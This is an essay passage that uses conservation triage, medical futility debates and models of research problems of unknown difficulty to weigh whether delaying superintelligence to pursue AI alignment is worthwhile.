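Vucetich, Nelson and Bruskotter (2017), in *Conservation Triage Falls Short Because Conservation Is Not Like Emergency Medicine*, imagine two paramedics who reach dozens of injured people and, for a short but critical time, can't get more supplies. A country's conservation budget is different because citizens can decide to spend more, and they usually have years to do so.

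Vucetich and colleagues accept that a charity or a government agency has to choose among species, since it can't set its own income, but they object to a whole nation reasoning as if it were a paramedic. They add that an agency is also responsible for asking for more money, and that talk of triage may undermine the request.

*Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage* (Wiedenfeld, Alberts and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that conserving species adequately would cost $76.1 billion a year, more than three times what the world was spending. That amount was less than a thousandth of the world economy.

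Possingham replies that openly admitting there isn't enough money for everything makes a stronger case for more. There is some support for this from New Zealand. In a June 2026 speech, the director-general of the Department of Conservation (2026) argued for new sources of revenue using BioInvest, the modelling system that helps the department divide its budget. The biodiversity budget was around 360 million New Zealand dollars, and according to the modelling, preventing extinctions among 900 threatened species and ecosystems would take another 207 million a year. It is unclear whether anyone will provide that money.

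Vucetich and colleagues describe a more troubling example from Alberta, Canada, where researchers estimated that protecting the habitat of woodland caribou from the oil and forestry industries would have an opportunity cost of more than 100 billion dollars. Killing wolves that prey on the caribou would cost only tens of millions. The analysis served to justify the province's decision to focus on wolves and give up on protecting the habitat, although most people familiar with the problem believed that the caribou could not be properly conserved without habitat protection. Vucetich and colleagues object that the language of triage hid whether Albertans were unable to protect the habitat or valued the industries more.

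### Are there hopeless species?

Wiedenfeld and colleagues also argue that very few species are known to be beyond saving. A tiny population does not show that a species is. The Española giant tortoise was down to 15 individuals in 1974 and now numbers more than 1,500. The tree *Ramosmania rodriguesii* recovered from a single plant to hundreds. Groc cites the southern white rhino, which fell to about 20 animals in the late nineteenth century and had recovered to more than 17,000 when she wrote.

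A list of successes can't show how often rescues succeed, because it leaves out the failures. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026) tried to include both in *Inevitable fates?* by identifying every bird and mammal species known to have had fewer than 50 individuals in the wild at some point since 1950. Enough time had passed to judge the outcome for 141 of these species.

Conservationists had taken direct action for 51 of the species, such as controlling predators or breeding animals in captivity. Of these, 31 (61 percent) recovered to at least 100 individuals and 6 went extinct. Of the 90 species that got no direct action, 2 (2 percent) recovered and 33 went extinct.

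The help was not assigned at random, so conservationists may have picked the species that were easier to save. If they did, the 61 percent is too optimistic for the rest. Smith and colleagues found no sign that the type of threat influenced which species got help, but they think some bias of this kind is plausible. The bias would have to be very strong to account for the whole gap. At the least, the results make it hard to defend giving up on a species just because few individuals are left.

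Defenders of triage can accept all this. *Prioritisation to prevent extinction* recommends treating triage as an analysis of what different investments would achieve, rather than a way to pick species to abandon. The formula fits that description, since a small population lowers a project's priority only if it makes success less likely or more expensive. Apart from the baiji, a Chinese river dolphin, Smith and colleagues found little explicit evidence that anyone had deliberately let a species die out for the sake of triage, and indecision was more often to blame.

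Even when a species can recover, the money might do more good elsewhere. The California condor population had grown from 22 to 381 by the time Groc described it, but the programme was costing more than 4 million dollars a year. Possingham said the same investment could save hundreds of butterfly species. The ecologist Stuart Pimm replied that difficult rescues teach conservationists what works, a benefit the formula leaves out.

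Wiedenfeld and colleagues want zero extinctions to be an explicit goal. They don't object to deciding which species to help first, as long as nobody plans to leave any out. That is a reasonable demand if the budget can grow in time, but otherwise some species will wait too long for help, even with zero extinctions as the goal.

### Who decides what a species is worth?

Paramedics agree that every patient's life matters, but people disagree about whether a wolf matters as much as a panda, and some think nature matters only because people use it. Vucetich and colleagues argue that this disagreement is the main obstacle to conservation, and that adding a value term to a formula does not resolve it.

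There is also more than one fair way to share out help. Wilson and Law distinguish three principles: equality gives everyone the same chance of care, utility aims for the greatest total good, and need puts the worst off first. They say conservation triage has so far relied on utility. *Endangered species recovery* (2018) presents the choice between need and utility as a practical dilemma for agencies, which can spend on species about to disappear or on those whose long-term survival would benefit most.

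The best defence of the formula is that it makes these choices visible. Anyone can see that weighting species by value reduced New Zealand's projects from 16 to 11, and argue about whether that was worthwhile. An official who divides the money by instinct also weights species, but in a way nobody can check.

### Where triage works for AI

Ranking by the formula makes sense if someone can fund one project without the others, and if the projects compete for a budget that can move between them. The people doing the ranking also need a common measure of value and some reasonable basis for estimating each project's chance of success.

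Parts of alignment research come close to this. A foundation with 50 million dollars for alignment could use the formula to compare research proposals, and a company could do the same with its researchers' time. But the formula can undervalue proposals that depend on each other. Suppose a safe system needs both a new training method and a new test to check the result. If each is useless without the other, scoring them separately would give both a benefit of zero, and the foundation would fund neither. New South Wales avoided this problem by scoring all the actions in a species' plan together.

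Delaying AI doesn't fit the triage model as well. Iserson and Moskop's *Triage in Medicine* distinguishes triage, in which a health worker assesses individual patients, from legislators' decisions about how to divide health funding between whole groups of people. Delaying AI is a decision of the second kind, because a government can't delay superintelligence only for those who would prefer to wait.

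Much of the cost of a delay also can't be moved to another project. Open Education Alberta makes this point about killer whales. Restricting the salmon catch in British Columbia to feed the whales costs the people who fish there, but lifting the restriction wouldn't free up resources for pine martens in Newfoundland. The chapter concludes that when resources can't be moved, refusing to help the difficult cases is just abandoning them.

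Similarly, the main downside of delaying AI may be that new medicines and higher incomes arrive later. If a government rejects a delay because alignment looks hopeless, people get those benefits sooner if things go well, but the decision doesn't free up resources for a better way of preventing catastrophe.

Those people have a serious claim, since someone who is ill today might live if AI produces a cure in three years and die if it takes eight. But their position differs from that of the second soldier, who gets the surgeon's attention if the first one doesn't, because they would also be among the victims of a catastrophe. A delay harms them in the easy case and could save them in the delay-dependent case, provided they live long enough to benefit. Whether they should favor a delay depends on how likely each case is and how long they can wait.

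### Why the best ratio can be the wrong choice

The formula divides by cost because a budget has to cover many projects. Dividing by cost can give the wrong answer when only one of the options can be chosen. Suppose, using invented numbers on the same scale as the earlier examples, that a six-week delay has an expected gain of 3 and a cost of 0.1, while a ten-year delay has an expected gain of 30 and a cost of 10.

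The short delay gains 30 times its cost and the long one 3 times, so the formula would rank the short delay first. But after subtracting costs, the short delay leaves 2.9 and the long one leaves 20, so a government that can choose only one should choose the long one. The short delay would be better only if the government could spend the 9.9 it saved on other ways to lower the risk, with a combined expected gain of more than 27. In the snail example, the money saved could go to four similar projects. Here, much of the 9.9 would be medicines and income that people get sooner, which a government can't spend on safety.

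Other ways to lower the risk include better security and mandatory testing. Many of them would work better alongside a delay than instead of it, because researchers would have longer to develop the tests. But they may still compete with a delay for political attention. Triage is useful again if, for example, a government can get only one AI law passed this year and has to choose between requiring a delay and requiring every developer to use the best available alignment method.

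The American lead over China may be the closest thing to the paramedics' limited supplies. If Amodei is right that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, they have a limited number of months of delay, and any they use now won't be available when models are more dangerous. But this limit might not be fixed either, since an agreement with China could allow a much longer delay than the lead alone.

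The chance of success is much harder to estimate for efforts to align AI than for efforts to save most species. The experts in New South Wales had to guess a good deal even though they could start from extinction risks for broad categories of species. Nobody has a comparable record of earlier superintelligences. Replacing one expert's estimates with another's could easily reverse a ranking of very different policies.

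The debate about pausing AI has a parallel in the argument over Alberta's caribou. Amodei makes two separate objections to a pause: that it is infeasible and that it is undesirable. If a pause is infeasible because nobody could verify that China was complying, better verification would raise its chance of success, and governments should consider paying for that verification. But better verification wouldn't make a pause worth having if the benefits of AI are too valuable to postpone.

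## Futility: when a small chance is treated as none

In triage, doctors compare one use of resources with another. They also sometimes refuse a treatment simply because it has too little chance of doing the patient any good. They call such a treatment futile, and would refuse it even if the hospital had beds and money to spare. In rationing, by contrast, the treatment would help, but someone else needs the money or the bed more.

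"Alignment is hopeless, so there's no point in delaying AI" is a claim of futility. It relies only on the chance of success being so small that it might as well be zero, not on there being a better use for the time or money. Doctors have argued for decades about when such a claim is justified.

### Three kinds of futility

In *Addressing 'futility' in psychiatry*, Kious, Levitt and colleagues (2026) describe three definitions of futility that doctors use for physical illness and ask whether they suit mental illness too.

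A treatment is **physiologically futile** if it cannot produce the intended effect on the body. Stimulants, for example, probably can't stop someone with schizophrenia from hearing voices, because they act on the wrong mechanism. A treatment is **quantitatively futile** if it might work but is too unlikely to be worth trying. For example, if the extended-release version of a drug did nothing for a patient's obsessive-compulsive disorder, the immediate-release version is unlikely to help. A treatment is **qualitatively futile** if what it achieves isn't worth what the patient goes through. A drug that reduces hallucinations but causes heavy sedation could be futile for someone who cares more about staying alert.

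All three definitions apply to a treatment, not to a patient. A doctor can call a fifth antidepressant futile without claiming that the depression is incurable. That claim would require showing that every available treatment is futile, and Kious and colleagues point out that a treatment that is futile now may not be futile later. Similarly, showing that one delay is too short doesn't show that no delay would be long enough.

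### What 100 failures prove

Quantitative futility needs a numerical threshold, and Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed one in *Medical Futility: Its Meaning and Ethical Implications* (1990). Under their proposal, doctors could call a treatment futile, and would have no duty to offer it, if it had been useless in the last 100 cases. The cases could come from published research, colleagues or the doctor's own experience.

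A treatment can fail 100 times in a row and still work occasionally. If it succeeds independently with probability p for each patient, the probability of 100 straight failures is (1 − p)^100.

| True success rate | Chance of 100 failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

Statisticians usually rule out a success rate if it would give a result like the observed one less than 5 percent of the time. If a treatment has success rate p, the chance that it fails in 100 patients out of 100 is (1 − p)^100, which equals 0.05 when p is about 0.03. So 100 failures in 100 patients put a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 percent on the success rate. A treatment that saves 1 patient in 100 on average would save none of the 100, and so appear useless, more than a third of the time.

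This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures. It falls to 1 percent after about 300 failures in a row and to 0.1 percent after about 3,000, but it never reaches zero. The bound applies only to patients like those already treated, and it goes out of date as medicine improves.

Schneiderman and his colleagues knew that 100 failures prove nothing for certain. They thought that doctors have to stop somewhere, just as a jury has to reach a verdict without eliminating all doubt. Others have set different thresholds. *Assisted death in eating disorders* gives a range of 0 to 2 percent for the chance that a quantitatively futile treatment will work. *Futile Care; Concept Analysis Based on a Hybrid Model* cites a definition that uses a chance of survival below 5 percent. For badly injured patients, *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* mentions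 thresholds of a 90 or 95 percent likelihood of death. The 90 percent threshold would allow doctors to give up on someone with a 1 in 10 chance of living.

### Who decides what chance is worth taking?

Health Progress, a Catholic health-care journal, described in the early 1990s how the conflict between families and doctors had reversed since the Karen Ann Quinlan case in the 1970s. At that time, families were trying to stop treatment, while doctors believed they had a duty to continue it. Patients won the right to refuse treatment, and some later began to demand treatment that their doctors considered useless.

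Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader argued in *The Problem with Futility* (1992) that the word hides judgements of value. A doctor who calls a treatment futile is often deciding what odds are worth taking and what kind of life is worth prolonging, as well as seeming to report a medical fact. In *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, Solomon, Lewis and colleagues quote Truog, Brett and Frader's complaint that futility's "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled".

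The case of Helga Wanglie, an unconscious woman on a ventilator in Minnesota, shows what they meant. According to the Catholic Health Association's *Futility, Autonomy, and Informed Consent*, the medical staff wanted to restore her to a meaningful life, and judged the ventilator futile because they agreed that they couldn't. Her husband hoped for a miracle and wanted to prolong her life, which the ventilator was doing. In 1991 a court left the decision with him.

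Truog and his colleagues accepted physiological futility as a reason for refusing treatment. Schneiderman replied that this definition isn't free of values either, because it assumes that the point of medicine is to produce effects on the body. Doctors once tried to lower diabetics' blood sugar as far as possible. They did lower it, but trials of strict control found no reduction in heart and circulatory problems, and in some trials more patients died.

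He also argued that doctors make these decisions whatever they call them. Surgeons refuse to operate on patients every day, and an explicit rule of 100 failures is easier to challenge than a surgeon's private hunch. Finally, he pointed out that trying to restart the heart can break ribs, and if it works 1 time in 100, 99 people go through it without benefiting.

That last argument is a good one, but it doesn't support a fixed threshold. If the treatment were a cheap and harmless pill, few people would mind 99 patients taking it in vain. The burden has to be weighed against the benefit. Kious and colleagues define qualitative futility this way: the expected burdens exceed the expected benefits, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

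This produces a threshold without anyone having to choose one. For a treatment with a fixed burden, the smallest chance worth taking is the burden divided by the benefit of success. If the benefit is 100 times the burden, the threshold is 1 percent, and if it is 1,000 times the burden, the threshold is 0.1 percent. So Truog and his colleagues were right that no single number can settle the matter, although Schneiderman was right that someone still has to decide.

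People weigh the same odds differently. Kon, Shepard and colleagues, in *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions*, describe a survey in which 32 percent of patients' relatives would continue life-prolonging treatment if the doctor put the chance of survival below 1 percent, and 18 percent would continue even at 0 percent. Some of these relatives may have doubted the doctor, since 40 percent didn't believe that doctors can accurately predict a 0 percent chance of survival.

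### From definitions to procedures

In *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement* (Bosslet, Pope and colleagues, 2015), the American Thoracic Society and four other critical-care organisations instead kept "futile" for treatments that cannot achieve their physiological goal. They called a treatment "potentially inappropriate" if it has some chance of doing what the patient wants but doctors believe that other ethical considerations justify refusing it. Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units* explains that disputes over these treatments need a procedure because there are generally no clear rules for deciding which side is right.

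The procedure has seven steps. The doctors bring in experts to help with the negotiations, tell the family how the process works, get a second medical opinion and take the case to a hospital committee. They offer the family a chance to move the patient elsewhere, tell them how to appeal outside the hospital, and only then carry out the decision. In an emergency, doctors who are very sure that the treatment falls outside accepted practice can refuse it after completing as many steps as time allows.

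The following year, Kon and colleagues, writing for one of the five organisations, brought back a definition because they thought doctors needed more guidance, especially in emergencies. They proposed that intensive care is generally inappropriate if there is no "reasonable expectation" that the patient will survive outside the hospital's acute wards, or will recover enough awareness to perceive any benefit. They didn't attach a number to "reasonable", and they allowed exceptions, such as keeping a woman with terminal cancer alive until her daughter arrives to say goodbye.

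Texas had already written a procedure into law with the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999. A doctor who thinks life-sustaining treatment is inappropriate can take the case to an ethics committee. If the committee agrees, the hospital must help look for another provider willing to continue the treatment. If no provider agreed within 10 days, the original law allowed the hospital to stop treatment and protected the doctors from legal liability.

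A 2023 amendment extended the 10 days to 25. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) describes other changes. Families get seven days' notice of the committee's meeting instead of 48 hours. The committee cannot judge the patient's quality of life, although it must consider whether treatment would merely prolong dying or cause severe pain that outweighs the benefit. A court can extend the 25 days only if it finds a reasonable expectation that another provider will take the patient, regardless of whether the doctors are right about the treatment.

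### How the procedures have worked

A survey of Texas hospitals covering the law's first five years got 197 usable replies from 409 hospitals. Only 58 of the hospitals that replied had used the procedure to review a case. Forty hospitals gave usable figures for a total of 256 cases, and their committees agreed with the doctors in 178 (70 percent). Most cases ended before the 10 days ran out because the patient died, the family agreed to stop or another provider took over. Hospitals rarely had to withdraw treatment against a family's wishes. But First Things' *Report on Texas Futile Care Law Shows Danger of Duty to Die*, a critical commentary, quotes the survey's finding that a small number of patients improved after the committee agreed with their doctors.

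Tinslee Lewis's case became the best-known example of a disputed decision. She was born with a rare heart condition, and when she was nine months old, her doctors in Fort Worth scheduled the end of her life support for November 2019. Her mother went to court, and an appeals court ruled that treatment could continue. According to The Texas Tribune's *New Texas law increases hospital notice before removing patients from life support* (2023), Tinslee went home in April 2022 and turned four the following February.

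If the hospital had stopped treatment on schedule, nobody would have learned that Tinslee could go home, because ending treatment on the basis of a prognosis can bring about the predicted outcome. One famous case can't show how often doctors are wrong, but Kon and colleagues report that doctors can predict outcomes very accurately for some specific conditions, can't do so for many other patients, and are often too pessimistic.

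The 2023 amendment also requires hospitals to report each case to the state. The state received no reports in the last four months of 2023, according to Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025). We can infer almost nothing from this about how often hospitals used the procedure, because they had 180 days to file and the law had been in force for only 122.

Elsewhere in the United States, doctors often avoid formal procedures. In *Decision-Making Approaches Used to Limit Potentially Nonbeneficial Life-Prolonging Interventions*, Batten, Weiss Goitiandia and colleagues (2026) interviewed 101 clinicians at three academic hospitals. Some described doctors who tell families they won't offer a treatment, or who never mention it. One palliative-care doctor sometimes gives relatives a little less information if they might seize on a 0.0005 percent chance. Another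 had avoided calling in a particular kidney specialist who might have offered dialysis.

Piscitello, Lopez Wolwowicz and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw*, interviewed 18 intensive-care nurses and doctors. None mentioned hospital policy as an influence on these decisions until the interviewer raised it. One doctor, after ten years at the same hospital, hadn't known it had such policies. These interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a carefully designed procedure may have little effect on what doctors do.

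### Thresholds ignore the stakes

A futility threshold is a rule for ignoring small probabilities. Philosophers have studied a more general version, in which you treat any outcome less likely than the threshold as impossible and then choose the option with the best expected value. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die in the next day, a risk such men didn't worry about. Bradley Monton, who defends the approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The 3 percent left open by 100 failures is about 60 trillion times larger than Monton's threshold.

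The obvious problem with a threshold is that it doesn't depend on how much is at stake. A 1 percent chance of preventing a 10-billion-dollar loss has an expected value of 100 million dollars, but under a 3 percent threshold it counts as worth nothing.

Treating a small chance as zero can also reverse a decision about whether to delay. Take the earlier invented example in which waiting loses little, and suppose the easy case has a 40 percent chance, the delay-dependent case 2 percent and the infeasible case 58 percent. Delaying is worth 41.06, slightly more than the 40 from building now. If a government treats the 2 percent as zero and adds it to the infeasible case, the value of delaying falls to 39.2 and building now looks better, even though there is no new evidence about alignment.

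Small chances can also add up. Suppose 100 independent research projects each have a 0.9 percent chance of solving alignment. A funder with a 1 percent threshold who assesses them one at a time would reject them all, yet the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.991^100, or about 60 percent. Anyone using a threshold has to decide whether to apply it to a project, a programme or a whole policy, and that choice may affect whether the work is funded.

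### The trouble with having no threshold

Without a threshold, an extremely unlikely outcome can dominate a decision if it is valuable enough. Suppose a stranger offers a 1 in 10^20 chance of saving 10^30 future lives. The expected gain is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive, so expected value apparently favours the offer over saving everyone on Earth for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that any guaranteed outcome, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of something sufficiently better.

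In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard this is to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, which seems well worth taking. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the person's ticket has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of giving 10^50,000 years, and the person will almost certainly die at once.

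The person can respond in three ways. They can accept every swap, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. They can refuse at some point, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid, and which means that no prize, however large, would compensate for a tiny extra risk. Or they can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. A probability threshold is a timid response. If the threshold is 3 percent, a 2.99 percent chance of a million years counts for nothing, while a 3.01 percent chance of ten years counts in full.

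Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that we should accept the fanatical conclusion because the alternatives are worse. One way to avoid it is to give less weight to additional good when the world already contains a lot of it. But then whether to take a gamble today could depend on how happy people were in some ancient civilisation, which the gamble can't affect. That is very strange, although many people will find it easier to accept than giving everything to the stranger.

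A decision about delaying AI doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle this, because the probabilities involved are mostly far larger than 1 in 10^20. The AI Futures Project's illustrative figures imply that the delay-dependent case has a probability of about 35 percent. Fanaticism becomes a problem if someone concedes that a delay has practically no chance of helping but says that the value of all future generations justifies it anyway. The same argument could be made against a delay, since there is also some tiny chance that it would permanently prevent a wonderful future. Nobody can tell which of these chances is larger, so neither should decide the matter.

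### Is delaying AI futile?

The philosopher Eric Chwang criticises the assumption that futility has to be about life-sustaining treatment. The definitions make sense outside hospitals. A delay would be physiologically futile if alignment were impossible in principle, which nobody has shown. It would be quantitatively futile if research were so slow that its chance of succeeding in the time available was negligible.

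Qualitative futility gives stranger results. In the earlier example, the expensive delay had a 25 percent chance of turning a catastrophe into a good outcome, but it was worth slightly less than building now. Kious and colleagues' definition makes that delay futile, but not the cheap delay with only a 2 percent chance. Most people would be surprised to hear the first delay called futile and the second worthwhile, so it's clearer to say that the first costs too much.

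The 100-case rule can't be applied to aligning a superintelligence, because nobody has tried it yet and there are no failures to count. After one failure, the formula would still allow a chance of success as high as 95 percent, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, there would be no second attempt. Researchers have plenty of experience with today's weaker models, but it can't be counted toward the 100 cases, just as a doctor wouldn't count patients with a different disease.

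An estimate for alignment therefore depends much more on judgement than a doctor's estimate for a common illness does. If one adviser gives the delay-dependent case no chance and another gives it 30 percent, a government that trusts them equally should use 15 percent, which is higher than any of the medical thresholds. Rounding a small estimate down to zero is reasonable only if the people who made the estimate have good grounds for being so sure.

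A decision about AI safety affects everyone, so people who disagree with it can't go elsewhere, as a Texas family can look for another hospital. Parts of the medical procedures could still be useful, such as second opinions, appeals and the Texas rule that the treating doctor can't sit on the committee. Similarly, a company that profits from building AI shouldn't be the only judge of whether waiting is hopeless.

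When doctors stop a futile treatment, the disease takes its course, but if a government gives up on delaying AI, companies go on building the thing that causes the catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom instead compares superintelligence to a risky operation, so in his analogy building it is the treatment. Like Wanglie's ventilator, a delay can provide extra years of life even if it fails at another goal, which here is solving alignment.

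Suppose the delay-dependent case has no chance at all. With the invented numbers, the cheap delay loses 5 in the easy case and gains 2 in the infeasible case, so it is still better than building now if the easy case has a probability below about 29 percent. The expensive delay loses 40 in the easy case, so it is better only if that probability is below about 5 percent. Someone certain that alignment is hopeless, with or without more time, should therefore prefer either delay to building now, just for the extra years.

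## Problems of unknown difficulty: what more time buys

Most people who want a delay hope researchers will use the time to solve alignment, not just that everyone will gain a few extra years of life. How likely researchers are to succeed depends on how much work alignment needs, which nobody knows even to within a factor of ten.

*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project, proposes a way to reason about one-off research problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well because it means doing a known task many times, which isn't true of fusion or alignment.

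### Why each doubling adds about the same chance

In Cotton-Barratt's model, each problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the amount of work needed to solve it completely. Any less work achieves nothing. Difficulty can be measured in researcher-years (one person's work for one year).

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years to solve. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude should give equal probabilities to 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000. Their belief is then log-uniform, meaning uniform in the logarithm of the difficulty. Spreading the probability evenly over researcher-years would be a mistake, because it would put about 90 percent above 1,000, which amounts to confidence that the problem is hard.

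If x is the least work that could plausibly be enough and y is the most, the chance of success by the time researchers have done z is:

chance of success by z = log(z / x) / log(y / x)

Doubling z adds log 2 to the top of the fraction, wherever z starts. So every doubling raises the chance of success by the same amount, log 2 / log(y / x), which is about 10 percentage points in this example. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years adds about 10 points, and so does going from 5,000 to 10,000, which takes 500 times as much additional work. Economists would call these logarithmic returns.

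The exact shape of the curve matters less than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt compares his model with one that starts from complete ignorance about scale, in which the chance that the next unit of work succeeds is α / z, where z is the work already done and α is a constant that would have to be estimated from problems solved in the past. In both models, the value of one more researcher-year is roughly inversely proportional to the number of researcher-years already spent.

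### When the problem may have no solution

Cotton-Barratt's model applies only if the problem has a solution, as he agreed when a reader asked how long people should expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. If the problem might not have one, he suggested estimating the probability that it does and multiplying the value of the work by that probability. Work on a problem that is 70 percent likely to be solvable is then worth 70 percent of what it would be worth if the problem were certainly solvable.

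This example uses invented numbers to show how failure changes the outlook. Alignment has a 30 percent chance of being unsolvable, meaning that no amount of work would be enough. (Infeasibility is broader because it also includes solutions that come too late.) If alignment is solvable, the work required is log-uniformly distributed from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years. Researchers have put in 1,000 researcher-years without solving it.

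If alignment is solvable, there was a two-thirds chance that they would have succeeded by now, because going from 10 to 1,000 covers two of the three factors of ten between 10 and 10,000. They have not succeeded, so only a third of the original 70 percent remains, or 23.3 percent. Adding the 30 percent for an unsolvable problem gives 53.3 percent, so the chance that alignment is unsolvable is now 30 / 53.3, or 56 percent.

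At the outset, the next doubling had a 7 percent chance of success (10 percent of 70 percent). Dividing by the same 53.3 percent raises that to 13 percent.

| Researcher-years without success | Chance that the problem is unsolvable | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 7% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 81% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% |

Surprisingly, the chance of success in the last column rises as the failures continue. Failure makes it more likely that the problem is unsolvable, but it also rules out the easy solutions, so if there is a solution, fewer doublings remain in which to find it. The chance falls to zero at 10,000 researcher-years only because the example assumes that no solvable problem takes more work than that. If the range went up to 1,000,000, then after 1,000 researcher-years without success the problem would have a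 42 percent chance of being unsolvable, and the next doubling would have a 6 percent chance of success.

Someone could reasonably think that alignment is probably unsolvable and still want to double the work on it. But each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, which matters for any rule about when to stop after repeated failures.

### From work to delay

Suppose 500 people work on alignment and, without a delay, have two more years before someone builds superintelligence. That gives them another 1,000 researcher-years, so the easy case has a probability of 13 percent. A delay would add more researcher-years.

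| Delay | Extra researcher-years | Delay-dependent case | Infeasible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 58 | 0.5% | 86% |
| One year | 500 | 4% | 83% |
| Ten years | 5,000 | 24% | 63% |

With the ten-year delay, the infeasible case combines a 56 percent chance that alignment is unsolvable and a 7 percent chance that solving it takes longer than the delay. Using the values from the earlier example, building now is worth about 13, and even the expensive version of the delay is worth about 23.

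The first added year of delay contributes about 4 points, and the tenth only 1.4. But if alignment is infeasible, each year of delay gives people the same amount of extra life. The value of each further year should therefore fall less for someone who thinks alignment is almost hopeless than for someone who expects the research to succeed.

### Where the model fails

A log-uniform belief needs a lower and an upper bound, and people sometimes know something about them. Doubling the money for a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody could have vaccinated billions of people with $2 million, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a large difference. Alignment might also require a large minimum amount of time, for example if any method needed years of testing before people could trust it. A short delay would then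 be worth much less than the model implies.

There may also be a slow method that people expect to work, in which case the chance of success would jump once they completed it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for something like this when they propose using a delay to make human researchers more intelligent, although nobody knows whether that would work either.

Researchers also have evidence beyond whether they have succeeded, such as being able to see that another 100 dollars today won't produce a fusion reactor today. The calculation for 1,000 failed researcher-years works only if the researchers would have recognised a solution. If alignment is unverifiable, they might already have found one without knowing it, so the lack of a recognised success is weak evidence about the difficulty.

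Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that the problem stays completely unsolved until researchers solve all of it. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, considers a field with many separate problems. If their difficulties span several orders of magnitude and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable, each doubling of work brings a similar benefit. This is roughly true whether researchers choose their problems perfectly or work on all of them at once.

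The pattern is only approximate. In one example with 100 problems, doubling the total work from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the returns to further work by a factor of 1.4 rather than the predicted 2. The pattern also fails near the beginning and end of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than the others.

Alignment could fit either model. If it consists of many problems, such as building better tests and finding out why particular AI systems misbehave, researchers can make useful progress in six weeks. If it depends on one missing idea, they will probably make no progress in that time, though there is a small chance they will solve the whole problem.

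### How much can tractability vary?

Some effective altruists, who try to find where money and work do the most good, measure a problem's tractability as the chance that doubling the work on it will solve it. Assuming logarithmic returns, they argue that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, and they take 10 percent as typical.

Suppose doubling the work on a problem gives a 10 percent chance of solving it. If the problem were ten times more tractable, one doubling would be certain to solve it, and important problems like that are rare. If it were ten times less tractable, each doubling would give a 1 percent chance, so it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much work, to get roughly a 10 percent chance. With 1,000 times the present effort, people would surely have a better chance than that of solving most solvable problems. So the chance per doubling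 should usually be between 1 and 100 percent.

The argument holds only if returns are logarithmic, the problem has a solution, and someone has a plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that in his time at Bell Labs nobody worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though they would have been very valuable, because nobody had a plan of attack.

Assuming all this for alignment would beg the question, but the argument shows how pessimistic someone has to be to put the chance below 1 percent. In the invented example, they would have to either start out about 91 percent sure that alignment was unsolvable, or keep the 30 percent and extend the range of difficulty to about 10^23 researcher-years, which is trillions of years of work by everyone alive.

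The pessimists at MIRI make neither claim, since they think alignment is possible in principle. They could reply that researchers have no plan for solving the problem, so more of the same work wouldn't help. That is a serious reply, but it's about current research, and people can dispute it by pointing to results.

Even if alignment is about as tractable as other problems, few of the proposed delays would double the amount of work done on it. The six-week delay in the example would add less than 3 percent.

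### The trouble with a best guess

Given this much uncertainty, a single best guess at the difficulty can be badly misleading. If 1,000 researcher-years have failed to solve alignment, an adviser who thinks it needs 1,500 in total will expect another 1,000 to solve it for certain, while one who thinks it needs 5,000 will expect them to achieve nothing. If both admitted that their guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten, they would disagree much less, and both would give the extra work a modest chance of success.

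Multiplying the average prize by the average chance of success can also mislead. Suppose a box contains one of two puzzles with equal probability. One is easy and pays 1 dollar, and the other pays 1,000 dollars but people solve it only once in 1,000 attempts. Trying is worth about 1 dollar on average, whichever puzzle is in the box. Multiplying the average prize of about 500 dollars by the average chance of about a half gives 250 dollars, because it ignores that the large prize comes with the puzzle that almost nobody can solve.

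A delay might matter most if alignment is hard, which is also when the extra research is least likely to succeed. If so, multiplying the average danger by the average chance of progress would overstate the delay's value. We can avoid this by separating the cases where alignment is solvable without a delay, solvable only with one, and infeasible either way.

### Are years the right thing to count?

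A delay adds calendar time, but in the model the chance of solving the problem depends on the total work done. With a constant 500 researchers, each added year raises that chance by less than the year before. If the field grew fast enough to double its total work every year, each year would raise the chance by the same amount until the work reached the top of the range of possible difficulties. A government that imposed a delay but let funding for alignment research disappear would waste much of the added time.

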